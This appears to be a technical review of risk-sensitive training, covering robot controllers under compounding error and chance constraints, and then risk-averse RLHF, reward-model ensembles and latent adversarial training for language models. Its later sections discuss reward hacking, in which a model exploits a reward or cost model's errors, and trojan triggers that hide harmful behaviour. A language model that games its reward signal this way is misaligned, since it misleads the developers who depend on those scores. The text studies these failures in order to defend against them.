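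Other results in the same ablation suggest that the runs vary a lot. When Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also added the weights to single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, accuracy under attack rose from 0.00 to 42.63 percent and clean accuracy fell from 87.60 to 76.46 percent. Single-step training is known to lose its robustness suddenly in some runs but not others, which probably happened in the unweighted run and not in the weighted one. They attribute the irregular results to the single-step attack, which they say explores too little for the weights to work properly. That wouldn't explain why weights this close to equal made such a difference.

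Adding the weights to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2 raised PR by 3.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. If PR covers only correctly classified images, the share of all noisy images classified correctly fell from about 29 to 28 percent.

Repeating the experiment would show whether the effect is real. One PAT run on CIFAR-10 takes about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so five runs with the weights and five without would take about five days. Testing $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.1 would also help, because a real effect should grow with $\beta$ until the hard images get too little weight.

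If the weights do nothing, PAT's lead must come from the sampler. Without weights, PAT beat every baseline on ResNet-18, by 1.0 and 3.6 points, but lost to the best baseline on WRN-50-2, by 2.7 and 2.5 points. The baselines were trained on changes of at most 8 pixel levels, or 0.03, while the test noise had a scale of up to 0.2. PAT's perturbations have no such limit, which may explain its advantage. The comparison also leaves out training with noise at the test's scale, which is the method PAT's bound actually supports.

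## Training controllers whose errors build up over time

A controller's output affects the next input it receives. The heater's power determines how warm the water is at the next reading, so an error at one step carries over into later ones. The whole run also fails if the controller is unsafe at any step. If the heater has an independent 2.3 percent chance of failing at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is 68 percent.

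Suppose the water's deviation from its planned temperature follows

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is fresh noise at each step and $a$ is the share of the deviation that remains after the controller reacts. With $a=1$, the standard deviation after 50 steps is 7.1 times that of one step's noise. A controller that removes a tenth of each deviation ($a=0.9$) keeps it at 2.3 times, while one that overreacts so that deviations grow by a tenth ($a=1.1$) lets it reach 256 times.

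A constant error builds up faster than noise. If the designer has misjudged the tank's heat loss, the temperature drifts in the same direction at every step, and with $a=1$ the deviation after 50 steps is 50 times that of one step. A program that treats the unknown heat loss as fresh noise at each step would calculate a deviation only 7.1 times that of one step, about a seventh of the true figure.

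### Learning the dynamics and the policy together

A policy is a controller's rule for choosing an action from the current state, such as a position and speed. PILCO, a method from 2011, trains a policy by propagating uncertainty about the state over time. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the procedure:

1. Apply random controls to the real system and record how the state changes.
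2. Fit a Gaussian process to the records. This is a model that predicts each change with a standard deviation, which is larger where there is little data.
3. Use the model to predict the distribution of the state at every step up to a fixed horizon, and add up the expected costs.
4. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower the total cost, run it on the real system, add the new records and repeat from step 2.

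The third step uses moment matching, with time steps in place of network layers. If the state has covariance $\Sigma_t$ and the model predicts a change $\Delta_t$ with covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$, the next covariance is

$$\Sigma_{t+1}=\Sigma_t+\Sigma_\Delta+\operatorname{cov}[x_t,\Delta_t]+\operatorname{cov}[\Delta_t,x_t].$$

The last two terms account for feedback. If the controller removes a tenth of each deviation, they add up to $-0.2\,\Sigma_t$, while $\Sigma_\Delta$ is $0.01\,\Sigma_t$ plus the noise variance. Adding these to $\Sigma_t$ gives $0.81\,\Sigma_t$ plus the noise variance, as in the example with $a=0.9$.

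The policy's weights $\theta$ affect the state at time $t$ both directly and through all earlier states, so the program calculates the gradient recursively:

$$D_t=A_t\,D_{t-1}+B_t.$$

$D_t$ is the total rate at which the predicted mean and covariance at time $t$ change with the weights. $A_t$ is the rate at which they change with the previous step's mean and covariance, and $B_t$ is the direct effect of the weights. This gives the exact gradient of the approximated cost without sampling.

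Deisenroth and colleagues tested PILCO on a cart that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In simulation, it succeeded in 94.5 percent of tests. When they kept the model's predictions but dropped their uncertainty, it never succeeded. The early data contains almost no states near the goal, so a model without uncertainty predicts essentially arbitrary paths there with full confidence. Replacing moment matching with linearised propagation lowered the success rate to about 83 percent, largely because linearising understated the variance and the error compounded over the horizon. On a real cart, PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience.

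PILCO treats its uncertainty about the dynamics as independent noise at each step. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, as in the heat-loss example. They consider moment matching itself typically conservative, but *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019) shows that it can also understate the uncertainty of repeated predictions, so a controller that breaks its constraints may pass a safety check.

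### A limit on collisions

A policy with low expected cost can still be unsafe. PILCO's usual cost function levels off far from the goal, so while the predicted state is far away, training favors policies with uncertain outcomes, since some of those outcomes might be closer to the goal. This helps exploration but could be dangerous near an obstacle.

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) adds a chance constraint. At each step, the program calculates the probability $q_t$ that the predicted Gaussian state is safe. It multiplies these probabilities to estimate the probability $Q=\prod_t q_t$ that the whole path is safe, and trains the policy to maximise the expected reward plus $\xi Q$. It runs a real trial only if $Q is high enough. Otherwise, it raises $\xi$ and trains the policy again. If the policy is safer than necessary, the program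 lowers $\xi$.

In the main test, a simulated car had to cross a junction without hitting another car. The tolerance was 10 percent per trial, and each method had 48 training runs of up to 15 trials.

| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 4% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% |
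| Safety check and adjusted weight | 30 | 526 | 6% |

The heaviest fixed penalty led to more collisions than the middle one, so a designer can't just choose a large weight to be safe. The adjusted weight met the tolerance without a search for the right value. In a harder task, a simulated swimming robot had to keep its joint angles within limits. It broke the limits in an average of one trial in ten, exactly the tolerance, so some training runs must have exceeded it. The check can only be as good as the learned model, which is least accurate early in training.

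### Splitting the tolerance over time

A tolerance for a whole path is called a joint chance constraint. Calculating the joint probability exactly is usually infeasible, so many methods use Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure at any step})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{P}(\text{failure at step }t).$$

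The joint constraint therefore holds if the tolerances for the individual steps add up to no more than the total tolerance, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains. The simplest choice is an equal split, which *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses. A total of 5 percent over 50 steps leaves 0.1 percent per step. For a Gaussian output, the required distance between the mean and the limit rises from 1.64 to 3.09 standard deviations. If the heater's mean power stays at 8 kilowatts, its power may change by only 0.65 kilowatts per degree of sensor error, compared with 1.2 for a single step.

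If the failures were independent, the equal split would be almost exact, because the true requirement would be 3.08 standard deviations. But errors that carry over from step to step make failures cluster. In the extreme case, one unknown quantity, such as a payload's weight, determines whether the system fails at every step or at none. The equal split then gives a failure probability of 0.1 percent for the whole path, when a distance of 1.64 standard deviations would have been enough.

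Random drift lies between these extremes. Suppose independent gusts push a drone sideways and nothing corrects its position. The probability that it ever crosses a line is at most twice the probability that it is across the line at the end. A distance of 1.96 standard deviations at the last step therefore keeps the total risk at or below 5 percent, but the equal split requires 3.09. If the program divides the same flight into 500 steps, the split requires 3.72, although the physical risk has hardly changed. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, warn that the problem may have no solution if the time steps are fine enough.

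*Risk allocation*, which Ono and Williams developed in 2008, divides the tolerance unevenly among the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to dividing a limited resource to minimise cost. If a robot with a total tolerance of 5 percent passes close to a wall on only five of its 50 steps, it can use 0.9 percent on each of those and spread the remaining 0.5 percent over the other 45. The required distance from the wall on the five close steps then falls from 3.09 to 2.37 standard deviations. Risk allocation doesn't remove the error from ignoring correlations.

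*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) avoids the split by recording whether the path has already failed. It penalizes each failed path once, whereas the version based on Boole's inequality penalizes every step spent outside the safe set. In three examples, two with a wheeled robot and one on managing a fishery, the single penalty gave a better trade-off between cost and safety.

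Multiplying the safe probabilities, as Polymenakos and colleagues do, also ignores correlations. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that such approximations can be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out that both formulas can underestimate the risk because they can miss collisions that happen between time steps.

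No constant risk of failure per step is acceptable for a controller that runs indefinitely. If each step independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 percent after 693 steps. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) study policies that draw their weights at random from a learned distribution, which usually gives every step a small chance of an unsafe action. They restrict the weights to a range for which they can prove that the system never leaves a safe region.

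### Sampling whole trajectories

Lew and colleagues keep the correlations by sampling entire trajectories. Let $G(x_t)$ be the amount by which the system exceeds its limit at time $t$, negative when it is safe. For each sampled trajectory, the program finds the worst moment and then requires the CVaR of those values to be at most zero:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\Big(\max_t G(x_t)\Big)\le 0.$$

With 100 trajectories and a tolerance of 5 percent, the five largest values must average zero or less. A drone with an unknown payload keeps the same payload throughout each sampled flight, so the calculation treats the resulting error as lasting rather than as new noise at each step. Finer time steps make the constraint stricter only when they catch violations that coarser steps missed. Lew and colleagues use this constraint to plan a sequence of controls rather than to train a network. EPOpt, a reinforcement-learning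 method, applies a similar idea to policies by training on the simulated runs with the lowest rewards.

The most common alternative, *domain randomisation*, draws new physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction, for each simulated run. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) writes the objective as an average over those draws:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{k-1}R_k\Big],$$

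where $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. This is noise training applied to the physics instead of the sensor, and it has the same weakness. A policy that flies fast with 95 payloads and crashes with the five heaviest may earn a higher average than one that carries all 100 slowly.

### A robot with an adjustable attitude to risk

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. An operator can change how cautious the robot is while it runs. The two tasks are to reach a target among fixed and moving obstacles and to pick up a cube.

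In the first phase, they trained a teacher policy that had an accurate height map of its surroundings, which a real robot would lack. A second network, the critic, predicted 200 quantiles of the total future reward. The training program then reweighted the quantiles so that the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes got a total weight of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\beta\big).$$

At $\beta=0$ the weights are unchanged. At $\beta=1$ the worst 10 percent of outcomes get 39 percent of the weight, and at $\beta=-1$ they get 1 percent. The policy received $\beta$ as an input and trained on values across this range. Groom and colleagues also tried CVaR, which uses only the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes.

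In the second phase, a student policy learned to copy the teacher's actions using images from the robot's depth camera. At first the teacher controlled the robot while the student learned to interpret the images. After 600 episodes, the student took control so that it also learned from the situations its own mistakes caused. Training on depth images without a teacher had failed, probably because rendering the images left too little memory for large batches.

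The students performed about as well overall as policies trained without risk weighting. The setting $\beta$ had its clearest effect in 800 attempts at one difficult cube position. Cautious settings improved the average reward over the worst fifth of attempts, while risk-seeking settings gave a higher but more variable average, because the robot grasped sooner and sometimes badly. This evidence comes from one situation, which Groom and colleagues chose because competing rewards can hide such effects. An operator also can't use $\beta$ to request a particular collision rate, because it isn't a tolerance.

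The method performed worse at extreme settings. At $\beta=\pm1$, the ends of the training range, the policies' response to risk degraded. With CVaR, performance dropped sharply below $\beta=0.05$, and training on the cube task failed. Groom and colleagues suspect that estimates from such a small part of the distribution are noisy. At 0.05, CVaR depends on only ten of the 200 quantiles, and at 0.01 on only two.

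The method accounts for noise but not for ignorance about the world, because it treats the critic's predicted distribution as correct. If a real floor were more slippery than any in the simulator, the critic might still confidently predict good outcomes, and giving more weight to the worst predicted outcomes would not reveal the danger. All the tests were in simulation.

### Tests outside the training conditions

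*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles and tested it with more obstacles and with larger ones. At each step, the policy proposes a movement, a risk level for each obstacle and an extra safety distance. A small optimisation program then finds the closest movement that satisfies a CVaR constraint on how fast the robot approaches the nearest three obstacles. Training passes gradients through this program, so the policy learns to work with it. The table shows collision rates over 500 runs.

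| Method | 20 obstacles (training) | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, with a safety filter added afterwards | 35.0% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
| DiffCVaR | 2.6% | 7.8% | 3.2% |

DiffCVaR was far safer than the alternatives in every condition tested, but it would meet a 5 percent tolerance only in the training conditions, not in the denser crowd. The safety constraint explains only part of its lead. A policy that encoded the crowd the same way but had no safety constraint had a collision rate of 19.6 percent at the training density, less than half that of the ordinary policy.

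The formal guarantee is also very weak at the settings used. The experiments allow a total risk of 50 percent at every step, and a run takes about 70 steps. If the three obstacles share that risk equally, the proof guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about one in five million. A 95 percent guarantee would require a limit of about 0.07 percent per step. The low collision rate is therefore an experimental result. In every test, the simulator also gave the robot the correct distribution of the obstacles' movements, even when the crowd changed.

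Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, changed the dynamics themselves. Their method, RAPO, replaces the expected value of the next state with an exponential risk that emphasises bad outcomes. It also trains more often on the simulators in which the policy does worst. Each simulator $k$ has a predicted value $h_k$ and gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta h_k}$. If $\beta=1$ and two simulators have predicted values of 10 and 8, the one with the value of 8 gets 88 percent of the weight. Limits on how far the distributions may move from their starting points keep training from concentrating entirely on the worst case.

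In one test, a simulated two-legged walker trained with its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength within 20 percent of normal. Kim and Sreenath then varied each separately from 50 to 150 percent of its normal value. The ordinary policy's reward collapsed outside the training range and domain randomisation only slowed the decline, while RAPO's reward fell modestly.

In a second test, a simulated drone had to move a hanging payload along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kilograms on cables of up to half a metre. The test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces.

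| Training method | Path error, training range | Path error, outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Worst simulated runs (EPOpt) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Adversary that disturbs the drone (RARL) | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The path errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they should. EPOpt's focus on the worst training runs gave no clear advantage over simple randomisation. The paper reports that the crash rates come from 20 flights, but 12 and 16 percent of 20 aren't whole numbers, so the rates may combine several sets of flights. If RAPO did fly only 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

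RAPO's theory probably doesn't cover this test. It applies to dynamics within a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training simulators, and that divergence is infinite if the new dynamics can produce a movement that the simulators can't. A payload twice as heavy as any in training is likely to produce such a movement.

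## Fine-tuning language models to make harmful outputs rare

A language model's errors can build up over a response, as a controller's do over a run. The model also draws each token at random, according to probabilities it computes for every token in its vocabulary, so a prompt that has produced a thousand harmless responses can still produce a harmful one.

If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, the failure probability for that prompt is

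$$p(x)=\mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,y\text{ is harmful}\,\big].$$

The prompts are uncertain too, because developers don't know what users will type. As with images, a model with a low overall failure rate can still fail every time on a few prompts. Even if it fails only 1 percent of the time on every prompt, a user who repeats a request 100 times has a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one harmful response.

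There is also uncertainty about which responses are harmful. People can't read the millions of responses a model produces in training, so a second network scores them, and its scores are sometimes wrong.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that has already learned from examples of good responses. People compare pairs of its responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a lead of 2 points means that they choose $y_1$ 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

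$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term penalises departures from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Training on a single score means trading helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, therefore trains a separate *cost model* on people's judgements of which response is more harmful. It then maximises the reward for helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit.

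### What an average hides

Suppose 1 percent of a model's responses have a harm of 10 and the rest have none. The average harm is 0.1, the same as for a model whose every response has a trivial harm of 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that if harm can't be negative, a limit of $\mu$ on the average still allows a fraction of responses just under $\mu/\tau$ to exceed a harm of $\tau$. With a limit of 0.1, nearly 10 percent of responses could have a harm above 1.

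The problem is worse in Safe RLHF, because its cost model gives safe responses negative costs. If 90 percent of responses have a cost of −2 and 10 percent have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which is below a limit of zero. The language model can offset its harmful responses by making its safe ones even safer.

### Training on the worst outcomes

CVaR removes this offset by averaging only the worst cases. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) added it to RLHF with a small change to the training loop. Their method draws a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, and updates the model only on the responses with the lowest rewards. Early in training it uses the whole batch, so the model also learns from successes, then gradually shrinks the selection to the chosen fraction.

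One test of risk-averse RLHF had GPT-2, an early language model, continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.47 before reinforcement learning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The scores varied widely across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 for the two RLHF methods. Gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller but more consistent across runs. On one, the score rose from 1.69 to 2.06, where higher means less toxic, and neither standard deviation exceeded 0.06. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

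The tail in these tests consists of difficult prompts. One response per prompt isn't enough to tell whether a prompt usually produces bad responses or just happened to produce one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead apply CVaR to each prompt separately in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They sample several responses to a prompt, and a small extra network predicts the reward that separates the worst fraction of responses from the rest.

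Whether CVaR is computed over all responses together or separately for each prompt matters when failures cluster on a few prompts. Suppose there are ten equally common prompts, and CVaR is the average harm of the worst 10 percent of responses. If one prompt always gets a response with a harm of 10 and the others always get harmless responses, the CVaR of all responses together is 10. It is also 10 if every prompt gets a response with a harm of 10 a tenth of the time and a harmless one otherwise. Averaging the CVaR of each prompt gives 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Pooling the responses therefore suits a developer who is worried about a few disastrous prompts, while treating prompts separately suits one who is worried about users retrying a request.

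Liu and colleagues also made the risk level adjustable. The model holds five sets of small changes to its attention weights, and another network mixes them according to the fraction of worst cases the user wants to guard against. This adds about 1 percent more weights. The table compares the adjustable model with models they trained at fixed risk levels using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The scores are averages over the worst 20 or 80 percent of outputs, and higher is better.

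| Training focused on | Avoiding harm, worst 20% | Avoiding harm, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable level | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On reviews, the cautious model that trained on the worst 10 percent does best in the tail but worst overall. On the harm task, it beats the least cautious model both in the tail and overall, so a user who cared only about harm would have no reason to choose a less cautious setting. A user might still choose one for helpfulness, which the scores for this task don't measure. The main experiments used a model with only 70 million weights, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned scores are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement.

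Responses in the worst 10 percent are also far from rare. If one response in 10,000 is disastrous, such responses make up only 0.1 percent of the worst tenth, and most training batches won't contain one.

### A guarantee about the average

A different approach keeps the limit on average cost but makes it harder to exceed by accident. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost during training. Afterwards, they generate responses to held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If this bound exceeds the limit, the program returns no model.

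Like the Cantelli and Gaussian penalties, the training constraint adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harm, but this multiple shrinks as the number of samples grows. It allows for error in the estimated average, not for the spread of harm across responses. The earlier example model, with a harm of 10 on 1 percent of its responses, has an average harm of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. With 4,000 test responses and 90 percent confidence, the upper limit on its average is 0.12, so it passes a test that requires at most 0.15. Its Cantelli value at a tolerance of 5 percent is 4.4, well above 0.15.

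In 30 trials with an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the procedure never returned a model whose average harmfulness score was too high. This puts the error rate below about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But every candidate model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. That lead is only slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce.

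The guarantee also assumes that the cost model's scores are correct and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with the starting model's at every quantile. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses do not exceed, their constraint is

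$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights spread the attention evenly, while CVaR weights count only the highest costs.

The constraint adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the starting model's responses all have a cost of 0, and the new model's have a cost of −12 in 99 percent of cases and 10 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is about 11.9, which satisfies the constraint at the $\kappa=10$ used in the experiments, although the worst responses have become much worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if no quantile deteriorates, and that this is typically close to true by the end of training.

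For a model with 3 billion weights, the cost model rated 55 percent of responses safe before reinforcement learning and 93 percent after Safe RLHF. The next test used HarmBench, a set of prompts that were designed to elicit harmful responses and were not used in training. A separate language model judged which of two responses was less harmful. The last three columns compare each version with Safe RLHF.

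| Weights | Rated safe on familiar kinds of prompt | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Power (rising smoothly) | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

On familiar prompts, the CVaR version's worst responses had a lower cost than Safe RLHF's, as its weights were designed to achieve, but its average cost was higher. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. On HarmBench it led Safe RLHF by only 3.7 points, well within the variation between training runs. The smoother weightings led by 8 to 10 points and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. This is modest evidence that giving more weight to the worst responses also helps on new prompts, and it suggests that weights with a sharp cut-off generalize less well.

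### Keeping a safe model safe

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo its safety training, even when the new data is harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab limit this damage with a chance constraint. They keep a set of prompts with safe responses and measure the increase in loss on each example, $\Delta_i$, since fine-tuning began. The constraint allows $\Delta_i$ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5 percent of the examples. An increase of 0.1 means the safe response is about 10 percent less probable.

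Because a count has no useful gradient, they replace it with a ramp that is never below it:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\ 1+10\,(\Delta_i-0.1)\big)\le 0.05.$$

At these settings the ramp simplifies to $\max(0,10\Delta_i)$, so the average rise, counting improvements as zero, must not exceed 0.005. This is still a limit on an average, but unlike the usual one, it doesn't allow gains on some examples to offset losses on others. It is much stricter than the original chance constraint. Among 200 examples, the chance constraint would allow ten to deteriorate by any amount, while a rise of 1 on a single example is enough to reach the ramp constraint's limit.

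The method has no penalty weight to tune. If $g$ is the left side minus 0.05 and $\eta$ is the step size, each step takes the direction $d$ closest to the ordinary fine-tuning direction that satisfies

$$\nabla g\cdot d\ \le\ -\,g/\eta.$$

To a linear approximation, a step in such a direction leaves $g$ at or below zero. If the ordinary direction already satisfies the condition, the program uses it unchanged. Violations can still occur because the program estimates $g$ from small batches. Each step takes about twice as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

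Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to label the sentiment of reviews. A classifier flagged 35.0 percent of the model's responses to harmful prompts before fine-tuning, 54.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 34.0 percent after fine-tuning with the constraint. With the constraint, this share barely depended on how much of the data was harmful. On school mathematics, the constraint held the harmful share at 36.0 percent instead of 63.7 percent, but accuracy reached only 26.7 percent instead of 63.3 percent.

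The 5 percent tolerance therefore limits only how far the model falls below its starting point, not how often the finished model is harmful. One of the starting models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave harmful responses to 78.6 percent of the test prompts. The constraint also applies to the probability of particular safe responses rather than to what the model writes. Any one long response has a tiny probability, so a model could keep that probability unchanged while harmful alternatives became more likely. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses instead.

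In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), "risk" refers to the model's departure from its starting point, not to harm. The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and applies CVaR or exponential risk to that departure token by token. After adjustment for length, its responses won 55.7 percent of comparisons against a fixed baseline, compared with 44.7 percent for the ordinary method and 52.2 percent for a token-level method without a risk measure, so most of the gain came from working token by token. These results do not show that harmful responses became rarer, and staying close to the starting model helps only if that model was safe.

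### When the score itself is wrong

All the losses on sampled responses depend on a learned score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why the reward model's accuracy on its training data isn't enough. Fine-tuning moves the language model towards responses that score highly, which may be unlike any that people compared to train the reward model. Some of them score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Exploiting such errors is called *reward hacking*.

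A common defence trains several reward models and penalises disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions, which use either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\min_i r_i(x,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second response has the higher average, 6, but its lowest score is 1, and subtracting the variance times $\lambda=0.1$ from its average gives 4.7. The first response scores 5 under both methods, so it ranks higher. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but it can be too cautious.

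*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a distribution and derives the penalty from it. One derivation considers the worst distribution near the predicted one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The standard solution is an exponential risk, which for a Gaussian reward equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses one reward model instead of an ensemble. The model outputs a distribution for each response, and the method estimates uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those of recent responses.

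Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that differ between models. If all the reward models overrate a response by the same amount, the variance of their scores is zero and so is the penalty. Averaging the scores doesn't remove shared errors either. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and half of the error variance is common to all the models. The response that a single model rates highest is overrated by 3.2 points on average. Averaging four models lowers this to 2.6, and adding more models can't lower it below 2.3.

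Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this pattern in practice. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members differed from the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a network learns from general text, rather than only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles didn't stop reward hacking, because the language model found responses that every member overrated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that different random seeds or different models don't guarantee different errors on the responses that training leads to.

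The tail losses have the same weakness. A language model can learn to avoid high cost scores by writing less harmful responses or by writing harmful ones that the cost model misses. CVaR gives no extra protection, because a harmful response with a low cost score never enters the tail.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Adversarial training needs inputs that make the model fail, and these are hard to find for language models. Text changes in whole tokens, so a search can't follow a gradient smoothly from one prompt to another. Some failures also depend on very specific prompts. A *trojan*, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

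*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the numbers inside the network. If $h_\theta$ is the part of the network up to some layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a harmful behaviour starts when some internal quantity exceeds 5, and ordinary prompts produce values up to 1. A search over prompts may never find the trigger that raises the quantity that far, but a perturbation of just over 4 can produce the behaviour directly. Training can then remove the behaviour even though nobody knows the trigger. If perturbations were limited to $\varepsilon=2$, they would raise the quantity to at most 3 and miss the behaviour.

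Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on failures that were not in the training examples. It made models more robust to trojans and new classes of attack in image, language-understanding and text-generation tasks. They also found that robustness training sometimes made models less robust to new kinds of failure, so developers can't rely on protection extending beyond the failures covered in training.

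The uncertainty set is harder to interpret here than for a sensor, because no data sheet gives $\varepsilon$ and many perturbed activations probably correspond to no possible text. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, training wastes computation on states that the model will never enter. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, which directs the perturbations towards particular harmful behaviours. This narrows the search, but the developer must name the behaviours in advance. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation, though its tests cover only language models used as classifiers.

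### Failures too rare to sample

If a model produces no harmful responses in $N$ independent trials, the true rate is below about $3/N$ at 95 percent confidence. Three million trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about one in a million, so a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still produce 1,000 harmful responses in that time.

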